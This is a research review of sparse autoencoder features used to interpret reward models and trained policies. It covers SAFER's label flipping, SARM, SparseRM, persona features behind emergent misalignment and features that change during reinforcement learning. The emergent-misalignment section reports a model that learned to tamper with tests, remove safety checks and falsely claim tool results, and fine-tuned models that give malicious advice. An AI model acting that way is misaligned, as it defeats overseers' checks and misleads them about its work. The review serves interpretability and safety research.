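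The safety datasets were too small to train a good dictionary on their own, so the researchers first trained the sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the reward model's activations on 100 million tokens of general web text. They then continued training on the safety pairs, using only the last token of each sentence. These tokens are usually punctuation marks, and their activations tend to contain information about the whole sentence.

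To find candidate features, the researchers added up each feature's strength over all the chosen responses (hᵢ⁺) and all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and calculated a contrast score:

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C).

C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 2/104, or about 0.02.

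A feature can have a high contrast score and still be unrelated to safety. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on high-reward and low-reward pieces of a model's reasoning. The dictionary's features separated the two groups well, but mostly by whether the solution was complete rather than by the quality of the reasoning.

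Shi, Xie and colleagues therefore added a filter. GPT-4o read texts that activated the features with the strongest contrast, and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only the 32 features rated 5. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80 percent of the time.

### Flipping and removing training pairs

The researchers used the 32 features to score every preference pair. A pair scores high if its chosen response activates the safe-leaning features more, and the unsafe-leaning features less, than its rejected response. If the features are right, a reward model learns to prefer safe responses from the labels of high-scoring pairs. Reversing those labels should make a new reward model worse at judging safety without affecting its other abilities.

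The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, after the researchers flipped 5 percent of the labels and retrained. They chose which pairs to flip using their features and, for comparison, three other methods.

| How the flipped pairs were chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
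| Ratings by GPT-4o mini | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| Largest gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Choosing which pairs to flip by their features reduced safety the most and did not reduce chat. Choosing them by reward gap reduced both, probably because the pairs with the largest gaps also train the model on general response quality. Results were similar for the 3-billion-parameter model, where safety fell from 94.9 to 75.1 and chat was 90.5. The result also held in the smaller model when the researchers varied the layer, the dictionary size and the number of features, with safety always between 63 and 81 with 5 percent of pairs flipped.

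The researchers could have run a harder comparison by choosing the pairs with the safety annotations that came with the training data. They didn't, so it's unclear how much the sparse autoencoder adds to those annotations.

The researchers also tried to improve the data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs, because they assumed many were mislabeled. The gains were small and uneven. Removing 4 percent of the pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, but removing 2, 6, 8 or 10 percent raised it to 93.4 at most. Removing random pairs gave scores between 91.2 and 93.0.

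Some of the paper's examples suggest why removal didn't help more. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen response gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses, yet the pair scores −1.39. In another, which scores −3.94, the chosen response explains how to turn a copyrighted cartoon into an animated GIF for personal use and mentions the legal uncertainty, while the rejected one refuses. The annotators' choices look reasonable in both cases. Removing such pairs would discard examples that teach a reward model not to favor needless refusals.

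### Does the reward model use these features?

The flipping test shows that the 32 features carry information about safety, but not that the reward model computes its score from them. The pair score weights all 32 features equally and does not use the reward head's weights. The test also measures new reward models trained on altered labels, not the one whose activations supplied the features. Features from an unrelated network can have a similar effect. Movva and colleagues changed a reward model's safety judgments by using features from text embeddings to relabel LMArena pairs.

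A small experiment in the appendix of *SAFER* is more direct. The researchers multiplied the strength of one feature, which responds to refusals and warnings about harm, by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The scores of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 points on the safety pairs and 0.02 points on the chat pairs. So this feature can affect the score, mostly on safety pairs, as expected from its label. But the experiment changed only one feature, and raised it to five times its normal strength, so it is weak evidence of how much the 32 features contribute to ordinary scores.

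The short labels also need care, because GPT-4o rated whether a feature concerns safety, not whether it goes with safe or unsafe text. Read alone, two of the labels suggest the wrong direction. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its contrast score of +0.59 means that its total strength was at least 3.9 times as high on chosen responses as on rejected ones. It may respond to refusals that mention the harmful request. Another feature is listed among the unsafe ones as "harmful or unsafe content", but its written explanation describes text that avoids violence and encourages respect.

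### When changing the data is not enough

Bhalla and colleagues, who predicted a policy's changes from features in its preference data, also tried to prevent some of those changes by either removing the relevant training material or subtracting a feature's strength from the reward during training. In one experiment, they targeted one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables. Most methods also reduced the other kinds. Methods based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall. A dictionary may divide bold text into several features for different contexts, so blocking some of them leaves the rest.

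The researchers had less success with four narrow behaviors that the features had revealed, including flattery in reply to speculative physics questions and made-up links in answers on sensitive topics. Even with the best method for each behavior, only the made-up links decreased by a statistically significant amount. Training still made questionable fan fiction somewhat more common after the researchers removed the matching preference pairs. They then found many more similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. A feature can therefore identify a real pattern in one dataset even if removing that pattern hardly changes the trained model.

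### SARM: a score computed from features

A developer can also put the features inside the reward model, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues did with a design called SARM in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026).

They began with an ordinary Llama 3 language model and trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from its middle layer, again using only the last token of each sentence. They then discarded every layer above the middle and attached the encoder in their place, with its weights frozen. The decoder has no role in the finished model. A new linear head gives each feature one weight, so the score is

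r = Σ wᵢ fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the last token of the response. Finally, the researchers trained the head and the remaining language model layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

This design avoids both the reconstruction error and the effects of later layers. The largest version has 65,536 features, but at most 192 are active on any response, so the full calculation of a score can be listed in at most 192 terms.

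### How accurate SARM is

The largest version, which uses the first half of an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The Skywork reward model, which uses the full 8-billion-parameter network, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored 72.3. Two smaller versions, built from a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 62.5 and 64.2.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the features, because the reward models differ in training as well as design. A closer test would train an ordinary reward head on the same half of the same network, but the paper doesn't report one. When the researchers replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The pretrained features therefore helped, but a layer that started with no learned features came within about five points. So a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the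 features' labels are accurate.

An outside comparison was less favorable to SARM. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of reward model on 36,000 pairs from a large mixed dataset. SARM chose the preferred response in 75.7 percent of test pairs, versus 83.5 percent for an ordinary reward model with a single output. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing design, so they had less reason to find the best settings for SARM. Still, the nearly 8-point gap makes it hard to conclude that building in features doesn't reduce accuracy.

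The layer the features come from also matters. In the 3-billion-parameter version, moving them from layer 14 to layer 7 reduced the RewardBench 2 score from 62.5 to 36.2, while moving them to layer 21 raised it only to 64.2. In Nadaf's measurements, by contrast, most of the Skywork model's score difference appeared near the end of the network. The two results are compatible because SARM's training can adapt the earlier layers to compute what the head uses, whereas an ordinary reward model isn't trained to finish computing its score halfway through the network.

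### What SARM's features look like

To label the features, the researchers ran the finished model on responses from RM-Bench and had GPT-4o describe the texts that activated each feature. The table shows four of their examples.

| Label | Weight | One text on which the feature was active |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The result of a chemistry calculation |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer further questions |
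| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | A description of services that steal credit card data |

The weights have the signs a developer would hope for. But a feature's contribution also depends on how strongly it activates, and the paper lists the weights without typical activation strengths.

The labels also fit their features loosely. One example for the ethics feature is an offer to answer further questions, which has little to do with ethics, so the feature may partly reward polite endings. The same sentence about making code reusable is an example for both the "calculations and programming" feature and the "general advice" feature. GPT-4o also rated how consistent each feature's examples were, but the researchers didn't test whether the labels predict when the features are active on new texts.

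Wang and colleagues ran such a test, using a version of Movva and colleagues' fidelity measure. The correlation between SARM's labels and its features' activity was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for Movva and colleagues' own method and 0.01 for a random baseline. If this result holds more generally, SARM gives exact weights for features whose labels are inaccurate.

One possible cause is that the encoder learned its features from the original language model and then stayed frozen, while the layers below it kept changing during reward training. Its features can then respond to different texts than before. The researchers labeled the features after training, which avoids out-of-date labels but doesn't guarantee that each feature still responds to one recognizable thing.

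### Editing one weight

A weighted sum makes a reward model easy to edit. To test this, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* uses the contrast score from SAFER to select the feature that scores highest on the safety part of RM-Bench. The researchers multiply that feature's weight by a constant and compare scores on RewardBench 2 before and after the change.

The scores of the chosen responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. This is evidence that the feature is selective, since the researchers had picked it using a different benchmark. It doesn't separately test whether the feature affects the score, because changing a weight in a sum must change the score of every response on which the feature is active.

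The comparison group could also hide side effects, such as higher scores for refusals to harmless requests. It combines rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses to every other kind of prompt, so a change in a small part of it would barely show. The researchers reported the shift in scores but not whether the edited model ranked responses more accurately.

Wang and colleagues' results show that larger adjustments can have side effects. They used 50 examples to adapt SARM to seven kinds of preference, such as humor or scientific rigor. Accuracy rose by 15.3 points on average, to 64.1 percent. It rose by 50.4 points for humor but fell by 14.6 points for factual accuracy.

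### SparseRM: a small head on selected directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind BiasReducer, aimed instead to train a reward model cheaply from little data. In *SparseRM*, they left the language model unchanged and used public dictionaries that other researchers had trained for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

To choose directions, they recorded how often each feature was active at the last token of chosen and rejected responses. A feature active on 60 percent of chosen responses and 20 percent of rejected ones would have a difference of +40 percentage points. They kept the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones. They then scored each response by taking the dot product of its activation vector with each of the 256 feature directions and feeding the results into a small neural network with 512 hidden units.

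As described, the trained part has about 132,000 parameters, less than 1 percent of the number trained for the comparison models. The language model still has to run up to the chosen layer on every response, so the savings are mainly in training. The table shows accuracy with Gemma 2 9B for different inputs to the small network.

| Input | Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
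| Dot products with the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| All raw activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Selecting directions by their features improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points over random directions. The raw activations did as well or slightly better. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from information that is easy to find in the language model's activations, with or without a sparse dictionary.

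Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions work better on new kinds of text. They used each reward model to filter the pairs that a policy generated for its own training. Policies trained with the SparseRM filter scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 on the three tasks, compared with 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 for the filter based on raw activations. The differences are small. They didn't repeat this experiment with random directions, so the advantage could come from reducing the input to 256 numbers rather than from the features.

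SparseRM is harder to interpret than SARM. Its small neural network can combine the 256 inputs in nonlinear ways, so no feature has a single weight. Each input is also a dot product with a feature's direction, which can differ from the feature's strength. Suppose two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.4, and only the second feature is active, at strength 5. The input for the first feature is then 2, although that feature is inactive. A feature's label, such as "negation or disagreement" for one of the selected features, may therefore describe only part of what the corresponding input measures.

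### Explaining a reward model or building a readable one

Nadaf's decomposition and *SteerRM* describe an existing reward model, though their descriptions can be incomplete. SARM's weights give an exact description, but of a new reward model.

A developer can't use SARM as a stand-in for an existing reward model just because both learned from the same preference pairs. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical data can keep the differing value biases of the language models they started from. SARM differs further because it has fewer layers and passes all its information through a limited number of active features. If the existing reward model favors long answers and SARM doesn't, SARM's feature list won't reveal that bias.

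Building the features in makes more sense when the developer plans to use the readable model for training, because the developer can inspect every term in a score and change a weight before any policy learns from it. The calculation is exact for a given response, but it doesn't fully predict what happens when the response changes. If rewriting a sentence pushes one feature out of the 192 most active, another takes its place with its own weight. Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on benchmarks but did not train a policy with it, so it's unknown how reliable its features would remain as a policy learned to raise the score.

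Other readable designs involve different trade-offs. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) trains a reward model to compute its score from human-annotated concepts, such as helpfulness and correctness. The annotation is expensive, and the design has the usual limits of a list prepared in advance. Wang and colleagues' own design divides the reward model into 20 smaller scorers and trains it to use only a few for each prompt. It matched the ordinary reward model's accuracy of 83.8 percent, and its labels had a fidelity of 0.38. The labels describe the prompts each scorer handles, such as competition mathematics, but not what it rewards in the answers.

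## What features show about trained policies

A reward model outputs a single number, which researchers can divide among features. A policy instead outputs a probability for every possible next token, and it has no output weight vector w that marks some responses as better than others. A feature may make the word "however" more likely, but this effect alone doesn't show what the policy optimizes.

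Researchers compare a model's features before and after training, or compare the features active on high-reward and low-reward responses. Both comparisons can mislead. A policy that has learned to write longer answers will also activate features for closing remarks more often, even if training did not reward closing remarks. High-reward responses also differ from low-reward ones in many ways that did not affect the reward.

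### Recovering a known reward

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, an early study first posted in October 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used a reward simple enough to check their results against. They trained three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews in positive words. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 to +4. The researchers added up the ratings of the words in a text and divided by five, so a text whose only rated words were "great" (3.1) and "bad" (−2.5) would earn 0.12.

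They then trained sparse autoencoders on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most during training, mostly near the end of the network. To estimate the reward implied by a model's activations, they used sets of three texts such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay", counting the distance as positive for "great" and negative for "awful". Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict these signed distances from the autoencoders' output, and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

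| Model | Kendall tau | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign | Reward before ablation | Reward after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best result, 0.093, means the probe ordered about 55 percent of pairs correctly. The other two results were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

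The sign results look much better than the rankings, but the two are hard to reconcile. If half the words were positive, the sign accuracy for Pythia-160m would by itself produce a tau of roughly 0.37. The two measures probably come from different sets of words, or from a set in which nearly all words have the same sign. The signs are also weak evidence about the language model's training, because the probe's training labels already included them. A language model never trained on the reward would probably also represent "great" and "awful" differently.

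Marks and colleagues wanted to find where a model had learned something other than the intended reward. In GPT-Neo, for example, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although VADER rates it +2.7. The comparison can't show whether the model learned the wrong value for this word or the probe misread the activations.

The ablation test, which doesn't depend on the probe, used GPT-4 to select features related to positive sentiment from their descriptions. The researchers then set these features to zero while the model generated 1,000 completions. The average reward fell by 13 percent in Pythia-160m and 5 percent in Pythia-70m, but did not fall in GPT-Neo. The selected features therefore contributed to the rewarded behavior in both Pythia models, but most of the reward remained without them.

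### What an accuracy of 99.8 percent measures

The researchers reported far higher accuracy on a coarser task. They used direct preference optimization to train the same three models and Gemma 2B, once on the HH-RLHF dialogues and once on a dataset that prefers toxic responses. They then used Llama 3 8B to write positive, neutral and negative versions of dialogues. A probe classified activations as coming from a positive or a negative version with at least 99.8 percent accuracy in all eight cases.

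This figure probably measures how easy the texts are to tell apart, since the labels come from signed distances between activations rather than from the feedback the model received. A distance is never negative, so the sign depends only on which version of the text the researchers designated as positive. The probe was therefore classifying whether Llama had made a dialogue more or less toxic. A principal component analysis of the probe's inputs supports this reading. A single direction accounted for 97 percent of their variance, and the two classes differed mainly along it.

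The problem is clearest in the toxicity results, where the positive and negative labels were swapped for the models trained to be toxic. A classifier separates two groups equally well whichever one is labeled positive, so the probe would score about 99.8 percent whether training had made the model favor toxicity, made it avoid toxicity or had no effect. Running the probe on each model before its preference training would show how much of the accuracy comes from that training.

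### Preference training through features alone

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) restricts training to act only through features, which avoids having to compare two sets of weights. The language model (Gemma 2 2B in one experiment, Gemma 2 9B in another) is frozen, and a small trainable layer called an adapter is added at one point in the network. For every token, the adapter reads the activation vector and outputs one number vᵢ per feature. The model adds Σ vᵢdᵢ to its activations, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, so a positive number amplifies a feature and a negative one suppresses it. A learned threshold keeps most of the numbers at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, raw outputs of 0.8, −0.8 and 0.2 become 0.3, −0.3 and 0.

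The adapter was trained on a version of the UltraFeedback preference dataset annotated by ArmoRM, the second reward model in Nadaf's experiments. The training method, SimPO, compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses. It uses no separate reward model during training and no drift penalty.

A language model sorted the features by their labels. One group covered ethics, safety and honesty, and another covered style, such as Markdown, lists and punctuation. In the 2B model, the adapter raised style features from 19 to about 50 percent of active features and lowered ethics features from 23 to about 13 percent. The 9B model changed in the same directions.

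These shares only count active features. To measure the features' effect, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and recalculated the training loss. They also trained new adapters that could not change style features at all.

| SimPO loss (lower is better) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
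| Changes to ethics features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Style changes contributed more to the improvement in the loss than ethics changes did in both models. Switching off the style changes undid 58 percent of the improvement in the 2B model and 21 percent in the 9B model, while switching off the ethics changes undid 1 percent and 6 percent. With both groups switched off, the 9B adapter still kept more than half of its improvement, so most of what it learned belongs to neither category. Its most strongly amplified features had labels such as "French instructions/computer terms" and "medical/health statistics", which suggest no obvious preference.

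In the last row of the table, the new 9B adapter achieved 96 percent of the original improvement without using any style features. The first adapter relied on style, but the training objective didn't require it to. The new 2B adapter achieved only 70 percent, so style features were harder to replace in that model.

The feature classifications are somewhat uncertain because the language model's classifications agreed only moderately with human ones, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.76. Ferrao and colleagues report that style features still have the larger effect under pessimistic assumptions about classification errors.

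A bigger limitation is that the trained policies wrote badly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare responses with those of a reference model, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent. Its score on a set of grade-school math problems fell from 76 percent to zero, whereas the same model scored 78 percent after full SimPO training. The adapter lowered the loss in a way that ordinary training did not, possibly by pushing a few features to extreme values. Its list of features is therefore good evidence about one way to fit the preference data, but much weaker evidence about what a normally trained policy learns from that data.

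Removing style features undid a little of the damage. In the 9B model, the win rate rose to 5.6 percent and the math score to 19 percent. In the 2B model, the win rate rose from 1.0 to 2.9 percent, but the math score fell from 7 to 2 percent. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the 2B model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the 9B model.

### Features for a "toxic persona"

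Features have been more informative about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to give bad answers on one narrow subject can start giving malicious answers on unrelated ones. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The training data contained nothing about crime, so nobody would have predicted this answer from a description of the data.

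Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation in features. This OpenAI team is not the one that compared SARM with other reward models. It trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and applied the same dictionary before and after fine-tuning, so each feature kept its meaning. The method had four steps:

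1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious answers, and average each feature's strength over all tokens outside the system prompt.
2. Rank the features by how much their average strength increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the models with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token. Keep the features that make the original model most misaligned when added, and make the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.
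4. Label the remaining features from the texts that activate them most.

Ten features remained. The researchers called the one with the largest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. Most of the others concern sarcasm or fiction, such as satirical bad advice.

Steering gives stronger evidence than a comparison of averages. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. But subtraction can push the activations past their original values, so it doesn't prove that the fine-tuning worked by strengthening this feature alone. Steering with the toxic persona direction led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire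 feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behavior found in any of the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to make bad advice more likely. The malicious character then also appears in other conversations. This explanation describes a way of behaving, which need not involve any particular goal.

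The toxic persona feature also perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models among those tested. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had chosen the feature partly for its increase in some of the same misaligned models. Mixing good and bad training data gave a more useful result. The feature became noticeably stronger when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. Measuring the feature could therefore give early warning of misalignment.

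### Which of these results involve reinforcement learning

All the feature results for GPT-4o come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers about code, health, law or cars. It also became broadly misaligned, more so when training started from a version without safety training. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or a character called "AntiGPT".

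This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of behavior. But the researchers observed the behavior only in o3-mini's answers and written reasoning, and didn't analyze the model with a sparse autoencoder. The same features may explain both cases, though the experiments didn't test this.

The reward hacking experiments also used different models for the reinforcement learning and the feature analysis. A model in the o3-mini family learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80 percent of programming tasks by tampering with the tests. It also became more willing to remove safety checks and to claim results from tools it couldn't use. For the feature analysis, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating. The toxic persona feature became more active in this model than in a comparison model, even though both scored zero on the main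 misalignment test. Steering the original GPT-4o with a feature for deception increased false claims about tools, and a feature for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on the removal of safety checks.

The researchers describe their task as fairly easy because they already knew the bad behavior, had prompts that produced it, and compared models before and after only a short period of training. When they used only the training data instead of the 44 prompts, they still found the main persona features among the 100 largest increases. But they needed a test for the known behavior to confirm that a feature mattered. In blind audits, by contrast, investigators have to find a planted behavior without knowing what it is.

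Later work has extended the method. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that counteract emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each subject area, and corrects for changes that any training on that subject would produce. The researchers then select from these by hand, prioritizing features whose labels concern jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm or refusal. This speeds up the search but makes it more likely to miss features with unexpected labels.

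### What changes during reinforcement learning

Two 2026 studies use sparse autoencoder features to examine language models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 13 checkpoints. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

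The researchers trained one dictionary per layer on activations from all the checkpoints together, because separately trained dictionaries would have divided and numbered the features differently at each checkpoint. They measured each feature's average strength at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a feature can't appear stronger merely because the trained model writes different text.

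Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest change at layer 6. The features that strengthened respond to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps. Those that weakened respond to connecting phrases or to the people, objects and units in a problem.

To test whether the change was in reasoning or presentation, the researchers graded answers strictly, requiring the right answer in the format used in training, and leniently, ignoring the format. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model.

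| Share of answers | Original model | Original model with added features | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under strict grading | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| In the trained format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Lenient accuracy changed much less in both cases, and random directions didn't produce the same peak in performance. In this early phase, the policy had mainly learned to present answers so that the grader could find them, which explains much of the rise in the strict score.

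Over another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so the model also got better at finding the answers. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning, and ablating them substantially reduced accuracy. But adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain. Adding a constant amount of a few features can reproduce a formatting habit, but apparently not a calculation that has to change from step to step.

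A policy that solves new problems may not have gained a new ability. In a test with a related Qwen math model, 29 problems went from wrong to right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, although a single attempt succeeded only 23.5 percent of the time.

### Features behind wider improvements

Training on mathematics can also improve a model's answers on other subjects. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by training copies of the same Qwen models on the same mathematical data, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They compared the resulting models using a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes several models with one set of features. Each feature has a separate direction for each model. If the direction is three times as long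 in the trained model as in the original, the trained model has 75 percent of the combined length. When that percentage is near 50, the models share the feature.

Most features were shared between the models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning added many features that were nearly exclusive to the trained model, while reinforcement learning added few. This is encouraging for researchers who want to describe a policy using features from the model before training. But a crosscoder finds only what a sparse dictionary can represent, so training could still have caused large changes of other kinds.

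The researchers then looked for features behind the wider improvements. They collected questions that the original model got wrong and the policy trained by reinforcement learning got right, and selected features that were more active in the policy. Fifty features in a 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in a 7-billion-parameter model met this condition on all five question sets. Setting these features to zero made the policies miss 14 to 46 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. Setting them to a high value in the original models corrected 13 to 56 percent of the wrong answers.

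These effects are hard to interpret because the researchers used only questions that the policy had answered correctly and the original model had answered incorrectly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the policy's score or raise the original model's. Since the questions are multiple-choice, changing the answer at random would sometimes produce the right one. The main results don't include a comparison with random features, which would measure this effect. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, suppressing random features restored almost as many rankings after paraphrasing as suppressing the selected ones did.

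The features may also partly represent how to answer a question. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five options, the original 4-billion-parameter model scored 20.1 percent, the level expected from guessing, and the trained policy scored 50.5 percent. The original 7-billion-parameter model already scored 77.6 percent, and reinforcement learning didn't improve that score. The smaller model may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in a usable form. Shi and colleagues selected features by their effects rather than by the words that activate them, so the selection doesn't reveal what the features represent.

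### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Comparing high-reward with low-reward outputs can also go wrong. Nagilla and colleagues collected 2,000 attempts at reasoning problems from GRPO training, half with high rewards and half with low, and trained a dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B's activations on these attempts. They found that the dictionary mostly separated finished from unfinished solutions.

The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. It is near 0 when they overlap and near 1 when each forms a tight, distant cluster. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features, and 0.79 after keeping only the features that individually separated the groups and projecting them onto a map. Selection can easily produce such a jump. If someone tosses a thousand coins ten times each and keeps only those that happened to land heads on the first five tosses and tails on the last five, the remaining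 coins perfectly separate the first five tosses from the last five.

The researchers therefore tested whether simpler properties of the texts could separate the groups. A classifier based only on words and short phrases achieved an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts. In a separate cross-validated test, a classifier using only the text's length, whether the reasoning section had ended, and whether a final answer appeared in a box achieved an average AUC of 0.70, with a wide margin of error. Of the high-reward texts, 99 percent had a boxed answer, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward ones. The typical high-reward text was also more than twice as long as the typical low-reward one.

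A public dictionary trained on ordinary text failed to separate the groups, even when the researchers selected the 50 features that differed most between them. The separation therefore depended on training the dictionary on these texts. It is unclear whether sorting the texts by reward mattered, since a dictionary trained on unsorted texts from the same source might have worked as well.

Whether completeness is a confound depends on the question. It is a serious confound for a researcher looking for good reasoning, because a feature that responds to "therefore" and a boxed answer can be active on a wrong solution. For a researcher asking what gets high reward, "finished answers" may be a correct part of the description. Early results from Du and colleagues show that a policy can gain a good deal of measured accuracy by learning the expected format. A researcher could isolate reasoning by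 comparing only finished solutions of similar length, some with correct answers and some with incorrect ones.

The same problem could affect training methods that use features, such as Zhao, Zhao and colleagues' *SAEPO* (2026), which gives more credit to tokens whose features resemble those in correct attempts at the same question.

### An agent whose rules are known

In all these studies, someone must judge whether a feature's label is right without knowing how the policy represents the task. A small game provides a clearer reference for checking labels. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player sorts colored shapes into four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the player learns only whether each move succeeds.

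The game has two possible rules. Under one, circles belong in bucket 1 and triangles in bucket 2, while under the other, circles belong in bucket 0 and triangles in bucket 3. The rules assign each shape to different buckets, so one move is enough to identify the current rule. A good player tries one rule and switches if the first move fails. The agent, a six-layer transformer, first learned from examples to make valid moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. In the games examined, it followed this strategy.

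The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations at the moments when it chose an object or a bucket. They also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's move from its features, which favored features that carried information relevant to the choice. They then compared the features with eight concepts, one for each of the four shapes and four buckets the agent could choose. For each concept, they selected every feature that matched the concept at least 80 percent of the time the feature was active.

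At least one selected feature was active in 78.5 percent of the decisions involving a given shape and in all of those involving a given bucket. But the groups of features were much less precise than their members. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3 percent of the time. Grouping lowers precision because the features' correct cases overlap more than their errors do. If two features are active on the same eight correct decisions, and each is also active on two wrong ones that the other is not, each is 80 percent precise but the pair is right in only eight of twelve cases.

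Some individual features closely matched the agent's strategy. One was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent uses it to test which rule applies. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, which consistently succeeded. Without the game's history, the label "circles go in bucket 1" would misleadingly suggest that the first feature represents a belief about the rule rather than an opening guess.

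The eight concepts describe what the agent does, and an observer could identify them from its moves. The overall scores therefore don't show whether any feature represents the agent's current estimate of the correct rule. Tan and colleagues also didn't change any features to see whether the agent's behavior changed. The game would allow a precise test of what a feature represents and whether it affects behavior. If a feature represents the first rule, strengthening it after a failed move should make the agent keep following that rule when it would normally switch.

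## Blind audits of models with planted hidden behaviors

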